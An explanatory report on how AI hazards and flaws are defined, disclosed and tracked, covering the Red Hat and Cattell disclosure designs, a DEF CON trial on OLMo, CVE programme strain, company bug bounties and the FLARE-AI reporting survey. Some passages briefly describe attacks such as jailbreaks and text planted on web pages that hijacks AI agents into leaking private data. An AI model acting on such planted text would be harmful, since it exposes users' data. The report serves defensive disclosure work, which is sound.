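# How AI developers, users, lawmakers and police can work together on AI safety risks

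## What are AI hazards, and who has to deal with them?

An AI hazard is a condition in an AI system, or in the way people use one, that may lead to harm but has not yet done so. A chatbot that sometimes misstates drug doses is a hazard from the day it goes online, even if no one ever takes a wrong dose. Finding and removing hazards usually takes more than one organisation, because each party knows something the others do not: the company that built the model, the business that put it on a website, the customer who typed the question, the regulator and sometimes the police. These parties have no settled way to share what they know.

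### The terms

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on its website, using a model rented from an AI company. The pharmacy has promised that the chatbot will not discuss prescription medicines, but an employee discovers that it will if asked in Spanish. This is a *flaw*, the broadest of the terms, which covers any condition or behaviour that breaks a stated or implied safety or security policy. The chatbot also sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms, a *hazard* that nobody has noticed yet. One parent doubts a dose it gives and rings a pharmacist, who corrects it. This is a *near miss*, an event that almost became an incident. Another parent does not ring, and the child ends up in hospital. This is an *incident*, an event in which the system caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. Someone also discovers a *vulnerability*, a weakness that an attacker can exploit, when pasting a certain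 text into the chat makes it display other customers' orders.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines these terms similarly for a tool that can send one report to several recipients. It defines both hazards and vulnerabilities as conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference is that safety engineers use the first term and security specialists use the second. Whether there is an attacker is a more useful distinction. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), security reporting assumes a malicious outsider and a victim who operates the system. In safety reporting, the system itself may cause the harm, and the people harmed are often outsiders.

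The word *hazard* has two meanings in this field. The intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses it for events or circumstances that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". An incident is actual injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment (the full wording is in the OECD's *Name it to tame it*). Safety engineers use *hazard* in much the same way. Engineers at Red Hat, a company that sells open-source software, instead define a hazard as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design" in *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024).

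This definition is practical because the developer writes down the intent and scope in a document called a model card, which gives people a fixed text to check a complaint against. But it also lets the developer decide what counts as a hazard. If the card excludes medical use, a wrong dose is arguably not a hazard, even though it could hurt someone. From here on, *hazard* means a condition that may lead to harm, regardless of what is in the model card.

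Definitions also differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts near misses, while the OECD's definition of an incident excludes them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists the boundary between incidents and near misses as one of the field's unsolved questions. It also notes that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

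### Why a hazard is harder to settle than a bug

An unsafe answer from a language model can be harder to reproduce than an ordinary software bug, because the model usually picks its words partly by chance. It may refuse a question and then answer the same question five minutes later. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, twenty times each, varying the random seed and the "temperature", the setting that controls how much chance enters. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests were refused on some runs but received partial help or full compliance on others. Even with the temperature set to zero, the results for roughly 5% to 12% of requests still varied, which Larsen attributes to small variations in how graphics chips do arithmetic and to inconsistency in the AI judge that sorted the answers.

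Those models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, so the percentages may well not apply to those systems. But whoever handles the reports faces the same problem whatever the exact figure. A user can send in an honest transcript, an engineer can type the same question and get a polite refusal, and neither has made a mistake. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single try matched the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time, but the disputed cases are likely to be among the other 7.5%. The engineer needs to know how often the model gives the reported answer, and few members of the public will ask a chatbot the same alarming question twenty times to find out.

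The hazard also depends on how a model is used. *Blueprints of Trust*, a follow-up from Red Hat (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), compares a model to an engine, which can't take anyone anywhere until somebody builds a car around it. A model that will draw indecent pictures on request does no harm in a program that only uses it to write captions. Accurate information about which drugs are lethal together helps a nurse but endangers a teenager in despair. The developer cannot tell these cases apart by examining the model, because they differ in the product and the person using it.

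Even when all the facts are known, people disagree about what counts as harm. Sidhpurwala and Mollett's team point out that the same output may offend one group and not another, and that standards change. A model can therefore become hazardous years after release even if its parameters stay the same, unlike a software vulnerability, which exists from the moment someone writes the faulty code. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people will classify the same incident differently. The OECD notes that some harms, such as damage to a reputation, are also hard to measure, unlike lost money.

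Larsen's results hint that the models give inconsistent answers to the kinds of requests that people are also unsure about. Of 112 requests that involved copyright, 89% got unstable answers, meaning that fewer than sixteen of the twenty answers agreed. None of the fifteen requests about self-harm got unstable answers. The evidence is suggestive at most, because Larsen sorted the requests by keyword after the fact and only fifteen were about self-harm.

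### What each party can see and do

Sidhu and colleagues observe that no single actor can see every sign of harm, because the signs are scattered across developers, cloud providers, partner companies and the applications built on AI models.

A developer that runs its own model can log what users type and what the model answers. It can filter conversations as they happen, use slower classifiers to recheck suspicious ones, and have staff or software review the logs periodically. It can also retrain the model, which nobody else can do if the model stays on the developer's servers. But the logs don't show what happens after a conversation ends, such as whether a user was hospitalized after taking a dose the model suggested. Automated checks also miss many problems within the service. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported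 38.3% of incidents. Those were service failures, which operators have strong reasons to watch for. Harm spread thinly across many strangers is presumably harder to detect, and some of it will come to light only if the people affected report it.

Deployers and users see the harm in context. The pharmacy knows that many of its customers are worried parents, and the parent knows what happened to the child. The pharmacy can rewrite the chatbot's instructions or take it offline, but it cannot repair a model that it rents. The parent can complain if there is a way to do so, but *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36% of the vendors it examined offered no channel for reporting flaws. The roles of developer, deployer and user also overlap, since the companies that develop the most advanced models also sell finished products and use their own tools. The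 World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* gives this overlap as one reason why responsibility is hard to sort out.

Public authorities see little of AI hazards directly, so they rely on the news and on what companies and citizens tell them. Legislatures can require developers to report hazards, regulators can demand documents, and governments can fund shared services that no company would maintain alone. The police can question suspects or ask a court for someone's records, but they investigate people, and arresting someone does not change the AI model.

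An open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run, changes this division of knowledge. Sidhpurwala and colleagues explain that such a model is mostly data, a file of billions of numbers called weights, which the developer ships with some settings and documentation. Whoever downloads it can run it on their own machines and need not send any logs back to the developer. The developer can publish a repaired version but cannot recall the old copies or find out who still uses them. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, held more than 1.7 million by mid-2025, according to the Red Hat follow-up. When a deployer runs one of these privately, the deployer and its users may be the only people able to notice a hazard or switch the model off.

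### How software security handles the same task

Software makers have faced a version of this problem for decades. They use coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the maker first, and the public after there has been time for a fix. OpenAI's (2025) policy is typical. The company aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, investigates it, asks the finder to keep quiet while engineers work on a fix, and then agrees on a publication date. If a flaw affects several products, or the finder does not know whom to contact, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can pass the report along.

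The industry numbers flaws under a scheme called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone knows they are talking about the same one. CVE-2024-43573, for instance, is a flaw in a Microsoft product. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, launched the scheme in 1999 with US government sponsorship, and more than 460 organisations can now assign numbers, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Unveils Roadmap to Modernize CVE Program*. A maker's warning, a researcher's article and a customer's scanning software can all use the same number. The number only identifies the flaw, so a customer still has to work out which of thousands to fix first.

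The CVE scheme is under strain. Its federal funding came within a day or so of running out in April 2025, and MITRE told The Record that it would add no new numbers without a contract (*CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*). The volume of reports has also grown quickly. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) relayed a September forecast of 96,000 numbers for the year, and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the count had passed 100,000 by 18 November. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants complained about duplicate reports and invented findings from AI tools, and about the work of removing them. A reporting scheme for AI hazards would probably face the same problems, with the added difficulty that its staff could not confirm a report with a single test.

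The existing scheme also has little room for hazards. OpenAI's policy excludes what its models say and do, including "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and invented facts, and sends reports of them elsewhere. The chipmaker NVIDIA argues for a similar limit. It says that CVE numbers are for "discrete, fixable weaknesses", and that most attacks on models exploit either the normal working of machine learning or the careless design of the application around it. This is reasonable, since a number is most useful when it points to a patch that someone can install. But a hazard without a number is hard to track across companies, and two people who report it may never learn that they found the same thing.

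### The call for collaboration

Sidhpurwala and Mollett's team proposed a parallel scheme, in which a neutral committee would assign numbers to hazards and a panel would settle disputes. Ten months later, no central body existed yet, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues settled for letting developers number their own hazards, which they conceded was "not an ideal solution".

In the 2024 paper, the engineers counted more than ten organisations working on overlapping parts of AI security and safety. They called such efforts "disjointed" and ended the conclusion with a wider appeal for collaboration between the producers of models and their "consumers, legislative bodies, and law enforcement agencies". Consumers here are the firms and people who adopt a model, so the word includes deployers as well as users.

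This plan lacks detail. The paper mentions the police nowhere else, and its proposed workflow has no task for legislators. It also doesn't address the fact that the four parties want different things from the same report. An engineer wants to reproduce the behaviour, a regulator wants to know whether anyone broke a duty, and a detective wants to know who typed the words. A user who expects the detective to read the report may leave out what the engineer needs. The paper doesn't settle what a developer should tell the police about a user, what the police should tell the developer in return, which reports the law should demand, or who would pay for the committee.

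## How would a shared reporting process work?

The Red Hat engineers left those questions open, but they described step by step how a report about an unsafe model would travel from the person who noticed the problem to the businesses that use the model. Two other designs from 2024 cover what developers should tell governments and each other, and how to give early warning of a dangerous new capability, which the Red Hat design leaves out. Nobody seems to have built any of the three in full.

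### From model card to public notice

In the Red Hat process, the developer fills in two fields on the model card before anyone reports a problem. "Intent" covers who the model is for, what they should use it for and how well it should perform. "Scope" lists known problems that the developer can't or won't fix. Sidhpurwala and colleagues illustrate intent with an image generator meant to make pictures that are safe for children and free of demographic bias. They illustrate scope with a language model that has no protections, whose developer refuses reports of prompt injection (text that tricks a model into disobeying its instructions).

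Someone who finds a problem checks it against the card and reports it to the developer. If the problem lies outside the stated intent and scope, the developer will probably close the report as invalid. If the developer accepts the report, a neutral committee issues a "common flaws and exposures" (CFE) number, which tracks the problem as a CVE number would. If the developer rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to a panel. Accepted hazards go into a public database, and the developer publishes an advisory that points to the entry.

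The last part of the process is a machine-readable notice called HEX (Hazards Exposure eXchange). It copies VEX, a format that software companies use to tell customers whether a known flaw affects a product. A HEX notice would give a status, such as "affected", "unaffected" or "fixed", and a reason, such as "guardrails in place". Deployers need this because a hazard in one product may be harmless in another. The engineers offered HEX as an idea to explore and left the list of reasons unfinished.

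The Red Hat engineers acknowledge that much of their design comes from *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), published nine months earlier. That paper includes the intent and scope fields, the CFE and the appeal panel, and its definition of a flaw is almost word for word Red Hat's definition of a hazard. Red Hat's main additions are the central committee and HEX. Its engineers left out the earlier paper's proposal to retest each accepted flaw automatically, which would catch an old problem that comes back in a new version of the model.

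The process includes a panel because AI disputes are hard for outsiders to judge. When a software company ignores a report, the finder can publish it and other people can test the claim. Cattell and colleagues argue that this works badly for AI models, because everyone expects them to make some mistakes. A critic can collect a set of answers that looks damning from a model that is working normally. A developer can also dismiss a valid complaint by saying that the error rate is within limits, and often nobody outside the company has the data to check.

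### A disputed report

Suppose an AI company sells local councils a chatbot that answers questions about welfare benefits. The company promises in its model card that fewer than 5% of answers will be wrong. A user submits 200 answers, of which 40 are wrong (20%). The company rejects the report because its staff checked a random sample of 1,000 answers and found 30 wrong (3%). The user appeals to the panel.

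Bad luck is very unlikely to explain the difference. If the true error rate were 5%, a random batch of 200 answers would contain about ten wrong ones, and more than twenty would turn up only about once in a thousand batches. The company's 3% has a margin of error of roughly one percentage point, so it is consistent with the promise. If both sides counted honestly, they must have checked different kinds of answers, and the panel has to find out how those answers differ.

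The user may have asked 2,000 questions and sent in a selection. At an error rate of 3%, that would yield about 60 wrong answers, enough to supply the 40. In that case the report shows very little, and the panel should reject it.

To find out, the panel needs the company's logs. Under the Red Hat rules, it may ask for data to back up a rejection, and the panel and the company then assess together whether the data are too sensitive for the user to see. Conversations about benefits probably are too sensitive, since people mention their illnesses and debts. The user could therefore lose because of evidence that only the company and the panel have seen, so the panel should find out who drew the company's sample, who marked the answers, and whether the chatbot changed between the two tests. It should also ask the chatbot the disputed questions several times, because Larsen found that answers can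 vary a lot between runs.

Now suppose that the user didn't select anything, but asked all 200 questions in Polish. If 5% of the chatbot's conversations are in Polish, the company's sample contains about 50 of them. With a fifth of those wrong, the sum looks like this:

- 50 Polish answers, 20% wrong: 10 errors
- 950 English answers, about 2.1% wrong: 20 errors
- 1,000 answers altogether, 3% wrong: 30 errors

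Both sides are right. The company's own sample contained the evidence, but nobody had counted the languages separately. Ten errors out of 50 would put the true error rate for Polish between about 11% and 33%.

The panel now has to decide what the company promised in the card. If the promise covers all answers together, the chatbot meets it. It would still do so if every answer were wrong in a language that accounts for 2% of conversations, because the overall error rate would be only about 4%. If the promise covers each supported language, the company has broken it. One of the sample cards in the paper by Cattell and colleagues avoids this ambiguity by applying a malware detector's promised error rates to each customer separately, provided the customer has more than 100 devices. A benefits chatbot's card could similarly specify "under 5% in every supported language". If the card is unclear,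 the fairer reading is surely that a Polish speaker may rely on the promise too.

If the panel accepts the report, the hazard gets its number and HEX notices go to the councils. A council that offers the chatbot only in English is unaffected. One that passes Polish speakers to a human adviser already has a guardrail. The others can switch off Polish until the company fixes the problem, without taking the whole service offline.

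### Two hundred reports in two days

Hackers tried out an early version of the process in August 2024 at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas. They tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024).

Judging the reports was hard work. The reviewers compared each one to a small scientific paper that needed peer review, so they did the quick checks first and sent most reports back at that stage, usually because the report showed one bad answer of a known kind rather than a pattern. To keep people interested, the reviewers began paying $50 for a striking single example and $500 for proof of a systematic failure. They then received so many jailbreaks that they stopped paying $50 for those by the end of the first day. One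 security engineer was frustrated when the reviewers at first turned down single examples. The engineer later earned some of the $50 payments, but was frustrated again when jailbreaks stopped qualifying. After several conversations with the reviewers, the engineer learned to build a systematic case and went home with $2,350. An ordinary user would probably need at least as much coaching.

The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the successes by submitting only the failures. A record like that would settle the first half of the benefits dispute. A company that hosts its own chatbot already has one, but when someone runs an open-weight model privately, the person making the complaint may have the only log.

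While going through the reports, the reviewers also happened to notice that OLMo's separate safety filter was set more permissively than they had expected. When the filter caught a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of inserting a refusal itself. The fault was in how the filter and the model worked together, which a model card for OLMo alone would not describe.

The trial is less informative about the appeal panel. Cattell and colleagues had planned for independent experts to settle disputes, but people from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged the reports, while volunteers helped participants argue their side. Cattell and colleagues also expected finders and developers to settle most cases between themselves, leaving the panel with a light workload.

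That expectation looks optimistic now that AI can write reports. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, permanently closed its reward scheme after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. HackerOne, a company that runs such schemes, paused its Internet Bug Bounty in March 2026 for similar reasons. Using AI to screen the reports is also risky. In one case in the paper, more than 80 AI agents, some told to attack the claim, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. The mistake was caught by a single practical test, which a panel weighing an error rate would not have.

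McGregor and colleagues suggest filtering submissions by the sender's track record, as commercial schemes do. This would save reviewers a lot of time, but it would also put people without a track record, such as a benefits claimant making their first and only complaint, at the back of the queue.

### Defining a hazard away

Another participant at DEF CON noticed that OLMo's card listed all common uses as supported, which could include legal advice. OLMo gave legal advice readily, and some of it was wrong or invented. The organisers responded by changing the card to rule legal advice out. McGregor and colleagues count this as progress because responsible users will now know to look elsewhere. They are right about that, but the model itself did not change. Under the Red Hat workflow, the next person to report an invented court case could be told that it is out of scope. A developer can therefore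 exclude a hazard by editing the card, which takes much less work than fixing the model.

Cattell and colleagues proposed a "common use" clause to address this danger. Once a certain share of users, or a certain number of deployments, relies on a model for some purpose, that purpose comes into scope whether or not the developer intended it. For common uses, the panel could also recommend publishing a harm that the card excludes. Red Hat's engineers left this clause out of their design. One weakness of the clause is that the developer would at first identify the common uses of its own model and may be the only one able to count them. Another is that the clause doesn't cover a rare use that is very dangerous.

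McGregor and colleagues also advise any organisation that can't judge reports about a particular use to prohibit that use and tune the model to refuse it. This suggests a stricter test, under which an exclusion on the card could count only if the model actually refused. If the benefits chatbot's card excluded housing benefit, the chatbot would have to refuse questions about it, and a report of a confident wrong answer about rent would still be valid.

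Reports should also be judged against the card as it stood on the day of the answer, which requires a record of old versions. The approach in Red Hat's 2025 follow-up would provide one. Sidhpurwala and colleagues give the example of an invented health chatbot that gives dangerous advice when users frame their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The company fixes the problem and publishes a new version of the card, with a log that names the hazard and lists the changes. A log like this wouldn't stop a developer from narrowing the scope, but people could see the change.

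### Who runs the committee, and who answers for an abandoned model?

Red Hat's engineers wanted the committee to be central and neutral, but they did not say who would appoint or pay its members. They suggested that the members could also staff the appeal panel at first. Appeals would then offer little independent review, because the people hearing them would also run the numbering scheme. The engineers added that each body should be neutral "and/or have good representation from major vendors/reporters", but a body full of vendors' representatives is quite different from a neutral one.

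Every obvious way to fund a shared reporting process has a drawback. If developers paid, they would be funding the people who judge their products. Government funding can be withdrawn, and the CVE scheme nearly lost its US federal funding in 2025. Dividing the work among many organisations, as CVE does, lowers the cost for each, but a central body still has to deal with disputes.

CVE hasn't fully solved that problem either. In October 2025 the CVE Board (2025) discussed entries that stay in dispute permanently. One suggestion was for a group with several perspectives to make the final decision. Others on the board preferred to print both positions on the entry and let readers decide. At another meeting, participants said that better oversight of disputes would take sustained investment and cooperation between organisations.

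Printing both positions would be the easier option for AI hazards, and it might work quite well in the benefits case. The entry would show an error rate of 20% in the user's batch and 3% in the company's. A council with many Polish-speaking residents could then draw its own conclusion, though the residents themselves are unlikely to read the database.

Under the 2025 follow-up, companies would issue their own hazard numbers in the form ASH-2025-0023 (ASH stands for AI Safety Hazard). Sidhpurwala and colleagues warn that this could lead to overlapping numbers and misinformation about what a hazard is and whether a fix works. Companies also wouldn't have to issue a number for a hazard they would rather not discuss.

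An abandoned model is a harder case, because nearly every step depends on the developer, who receives the report, does the triage and writes the advisory. The reporter can appeal if the developer refuses to acknowledge the hazard, but the 2024 paper sets no deadline after which silence counts as a refusal. The panel also needs a model card to judge the report against, and more than half of the repositories on Hugging Face have incomplete documentation, according to Sidhpurwala and colleagues. Taken literally, the definition of a hazard implies that a model with no stated intent can't have one.

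At the July 2026 forum, an official from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that AI tools were finding flaws in abandoned projects, and that nobody was clearly responsible for numbering them (CVE Program notes record the talk). CVE partly solves this with "numbering authorities of last resort", which handle flaws outside everyone else's remit. A committee for AI hazards could do the same for abandoned models. If a model had no model card, the committee could judge it as if it had one promising ordinary competence. Numbering a hazard would give people still running the model a reason to stop, though it wouldn't fix the model.

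### Reporting to governments and rivals

Lawmakers and police could both be useful to the Red Hat process, but its workflow doesn't include either. A legislature could set a deadline for answering reports, or pay for the committee. If a report showed someone using the benefits chatbot to prepare hundreds of false claims, it might need to go to the police.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose a much larger role for governments. Companies with the most advanced models would regularly report on how they build and deploy those models, on risks and harms, and on safeguards. Only government would receive the details of development and deployment, such as training data and upcoming training runs. Other developers and independent experts would also receive the information about risks and harms,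 including near misses, and the descriptions of safeguards. If a model wrote malware that criminals then used, rival companies would hear about the incident but not about how the developer trained the model.

Only developers that contribute reports would receive them, so that companies can't take information without giving any. But a warning may do the most good at a company with a weak safety team, and that company could also be the least willing to join.

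Kolt and colleagues expect developers to worry about trade secrets, reputation and lawsuits. They also warn that requiring companies to disclose test results could lead some to test less. Their remedies include removing the company's name from reports that go to rivals, although the details of a test may still identify the company. Companies could also pay a deposit and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith. Lawmakers could add legal protection for those who report, penalties for false reports, and money for agencies to hire people who understand the reports.

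Ordinary users have no part in this design. The benefits claimant would have nowhere to send the 200 answers, and neither the councils nor the police would receive reports. The suggested American recipients are bodies such as the AI Safety Institute, the National Security Council and the Federal Trade Commission.

An early-warning design from June 2024 deals with capabilities rather than errors. A model that can break into a power grid's software may be working as its developer intended, so Red Hat's definition of a hazard would not cover it. Under this design, whoever discovers such a capability, perhaps the developer, an outside tester or a government laboratory, reports it to a coordinator, ideally an office created by the US Congress. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to "defenders" who can act on them: government agencies, AI companies, or businesses such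 as the firms that make DNA to order.

In the design's hypothetical example, a company finds partway through training that its model can discover and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA confirms the result, and the company tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find the weaknesses and get them patched, so when a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect. The plan works only if attackers either don't know about the capability or don't have access to a model that has it. Once a developer releases such a model with open weights, anyone who hears about the capability can use it.

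The designers interviewed 66 experts and identified four gaps in the arrangements of the time:

- **Evaluation:** tests for dangerous capabilities were unreliable and hard to transfer from one company's model to another's, and people disagreed about which capabilities were dangerous.
- **Reporting:** companies feared leaks, and testers risked breaking the law, for example by getting a model to work out classified nuclear information.
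- **Coordination:** no US office had the job and the resources to collect reports and pass them on. The existing duty to report test results rested on a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.
- **Defence:** some agencies had experience with biological or cyber threats, but none clearly had responsibility for a model that deceives people or acts on its own.

Better coordination would not fill the other gaps. An office that receives an alarming report about a deceptive model would still need a test it can trust and someone to send the report to.

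The designs also differ on secrecy. Red Hat's process ends with a public entry, while the early-warning process keeps a discovery quiet for as long as defenders need. Each suits its intended cases, since councils should hear about the Polish answers quickly and nobody should publish a working recipe for a pathogen. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a compromise in which the company publishes the hazard but shares the exact prompts and filter settings only through trusted channels. That could work for a jailbreak, but it is less useful when the existence of the capability is the secret. A shared process would therefore need someone to decide, early and with little information, which route a report should take.

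### What has been adopted so far

No one appears to have set up the committee or issued a CFE number. Red Hat has published trial code that generates system cards automatically while a company builds its software. Most other developments have been in security, within the CVE programme.

At first, the programme had little experience with AI models. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues could cite two entries for machine-learning flaws. One concerned an email filter that attackers could copy by studying its scores, and the other a language-model tool that attackers could get to run their code. A trick for getting malware past an AI-based detector received a public warning but no number. In June 2026, Longpre and colleagues still described a lack of precedent for many such cases.

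By October 2025 a working group had drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI products should get CVE numbers. According to the CVE Board minutes, the group concentrated on prompt injection and on model files that can run hidden code when opened. It stressed that most problems arise in applications built on models, not in the models themselves. This may well be right for security flaws, but it hardly covers a chatbot that gives wrong answers. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) sorted the programme's entries into non-AI flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain and attacks on models. The Polish answers would not fit easily into any of these categories.

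The closest thing to HEX is a trial for ordinary software. When a component has a flaw, companies that use it in their products can add a statement to its CVE entry saying whether the flaw affects those products. The CVE Board, when planning the trial, gave the example of Microsoft doing this for a flaw in curl. The trial began on 1 April 2026, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026). If it works, deployers of AI models could add similar statements about their own products, which would help most when the original developer has disappeared.

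AI companies are also joining the CVE programme, but to find bugs in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported that CISA wants to involve them more closely.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the terms for a six-month trial in which leading AI companies could assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities that their models discover. The companies must have a person check each finding, supply evidence that others can reproduce, and tell the software's maker before the public. If the maker doesn't issue CVE numbers itself, the AI company may assign one after 72 hours, provided no one else has. The Red Hat workflow has no deadline of this kind. But the trial covers flaws in software, and participating companies accept no new duty to handle complaints about what their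 own chatbots tell people.

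## Where can users and researchers report a problem?

Someone outside an AI company can report a problem to the company, to an organisation that coordinates security fixes, or to a public database. No single channel both accepts every kind of problem and can get it fixed, so people have to identify the kind of problem before they know where to report it. In the earlier pharmacy example, the text that makes the chatbot display other customers' orders is a security vulnerability, which most channels accept. The chatbot also confuses milligrams with micrograms, but schemes that pay for reports mostly exclude wrong answers like this.

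### What AI companies accept

The large developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, and handle complaints about what a model says separately. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a safety bounty to its security bounty. It mainly covers agents, AI systems that take actions such as browsing the web or sending messages. For example, a researcher could report that text planted on a web page can take over a visitor's agent and make it leak private data, if the attack works at least half the time. The bounty excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a "discrete" fix.

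The 50% rule sensibly keeps staff from investigating flukes, because a model's answers vary so much between runs. But it is a poor measure of how much damage an attack could do. If text planted on a page hijacked one in five agents, and 10,000 people's agents visited the page, the attack would hijack about 2,000 of them and still not qualify.

A wrong dose would probably not qualify either, because there may be no discrete fix short of retraining the model. The report would go to OpenAI's general content form instead. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems for their FLARE-AI study and found no process for publishing reports submitted through that form or sharing them with anyone else.

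Anthropic divides reports in a similar way. Its public bounty covers its infrastructure and code, and people must email reports of jailbreaks, harmful content or invented facts. The company promises to acknowledge bounty reports within three business days but may close unproven reports written by AI. Google's bounty accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack that the company defines, and complaints about content go elsewhere.

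Jailbreaks can still earn money in private programmes. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the company pays up to $35,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, which here means one that works on a wide range of forbidden questions about biological threats. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, as they must for OpenAI's biology bounty. Under Anthropic's agreement, the finder may not reveal a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. Secrecy makes sense for this subject, but if the same jailbreak works on a rival's model, the finder apparently needs Anthropic's consent to warn the rival. People in the public bounty are free to report similar vulnerabilities to other companies.

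### Coordinators and public databases

The table lists the twelve systems surveyed by Longpre and colleagues, who looked at most of the forms between July 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic has since moved its vulnerability reports to the public bounty, and OpenAI's safety bounty came too late to be included.

| System | What it accepts | Fields: required / total | What happens to a report |
|---|---|---|---|
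| OpenAI content form | Safety incidents in OpenAI's products | 6–9 / 12–15 | OpenAI handles it internally |
| OpenAI security bounty | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 4 / 7 | Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, does the triage |
| Anthropic vulnerability form | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | 5 / 9–20 | Anthropic investigates, with HackerOne running the form |
| Google AI bounty | Vulnerabilities in Google's AI products | 8–9 / 10–12 | Google investigates and may pay |
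| Mozilla's 0DIN | Flaws in any company's AI | 9 / 10 | 0DIN contacts the company and may pay |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 / 23–29 | Staff contact the companies affected |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 / 28–45 | The agency helps with the response |
| MITRE ATLAS | AI incidents, mainly attacks | 15 / 53 | Analysts study the methods and defences |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 / 13–19 | It may enter a public database |
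| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 7 / 19 | It may enter a public database |
| AIAAIC | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 9 / 10 | It may enter a public database |
| OECD framework | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 7 / 29 | Some governments use it internally |

The CERT Coordination Center is the most useful of these when a flaw affects several companies. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the centre's experts review a report with the university's AI security response team. If they confirm the problem, they arrange disclosure with the developers and the businesses that have built the model into their products. They can also issue CVE numbers and publish warnings. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI response team, says someone who spots a problem in one model is usually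 "not looking across all the vendors" whose models might have the same flaw.

CISA's form is for organisations that have had a security incident, especially in government or critical infrastructure. MITRE ATLAS collects examples of attacks on AI systems so that defenders can learn the methods. The pharmacy could use either after a security breach, but neither is well suited to a parent reporting a wrong dose.

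The public databases take a wider range of problems, but they can't make a company act. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, sorts failures under security, ethics and performance. AIAAIC, which independent researchers run, also collects controversies. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but it gathers cases that have appeared in the news, so a wrong dose that a pharmacist corrects over the phone is unlikely to get in. These databases help researchers notice recurring failures, but they do little to protect the next customer who asks about a dose.

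The OECD's incident monitor relies on news coverage rather than on reports from the public. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* provides a standard set of questions for reports, so that governments can collect comparable information while responding to incidents under their own laws. The OECD started with 88 possible criteria from its own classification of AI systems, the AI Incident Database, a product recall portal and the monitor. It then weighed their relevance and how often they came up, asked policymakers and AI experts for comments, and cut the list to 29.

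The OECD framework has 29 criteria, seven of them compulsory, covering the incident, the AI system and the effects on people and the planet. In the survey by Longpre and colleagues, the framework covered 21 kinds of information, more than any of the other eleven systems. MITRE's form covered 19 despite having 53 fields, so a longer form doesn't necessarily collect more kinds of information. Countries including the Netherlands use the OECD framework to share information internally, but at the time of the survey no public form was based on it.

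### One form for everyone

Longpre and colleagues compared the twelve systems to work out what a shared form would need. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI companies, security coordinators, incident databases and universities. The experts tried early versions of FLARE-AI or answered questions about it, and some security researchers used it to report real flaws they had already found.

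Many of the AI researchers didn't know that reporting channels existed or which one suited their problem. They also couldn't easily find out what would happen to a report. Only three of the twelve systems allow anonymous reports: Anthropic's form, the CERT Coordination Center and the AI Incident Database. Nine offer a route to publication, and eight have some process for coordinating with other organisations. The last figure may overstate how much coordination happens, since the team found little evidence that AI developers actually share reports with competitors. FLARE-AI includes a directory of 15 reporting systems that explains when to use each.

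The survey also found that the systems differ in what they accept and how they classify it. FLARE-AI accepts any flaw and classifies it with three yes-or-no questions, so the reporter doesn't need to know the category names. The questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The pharmacy's order leak hasn't caused harm, but someone with bad intent could use it, so it would be a vulnerability. The dose confusion hasn't caused harm either and isn't something such a person could use, so it would be a hazard until someone is hurt.

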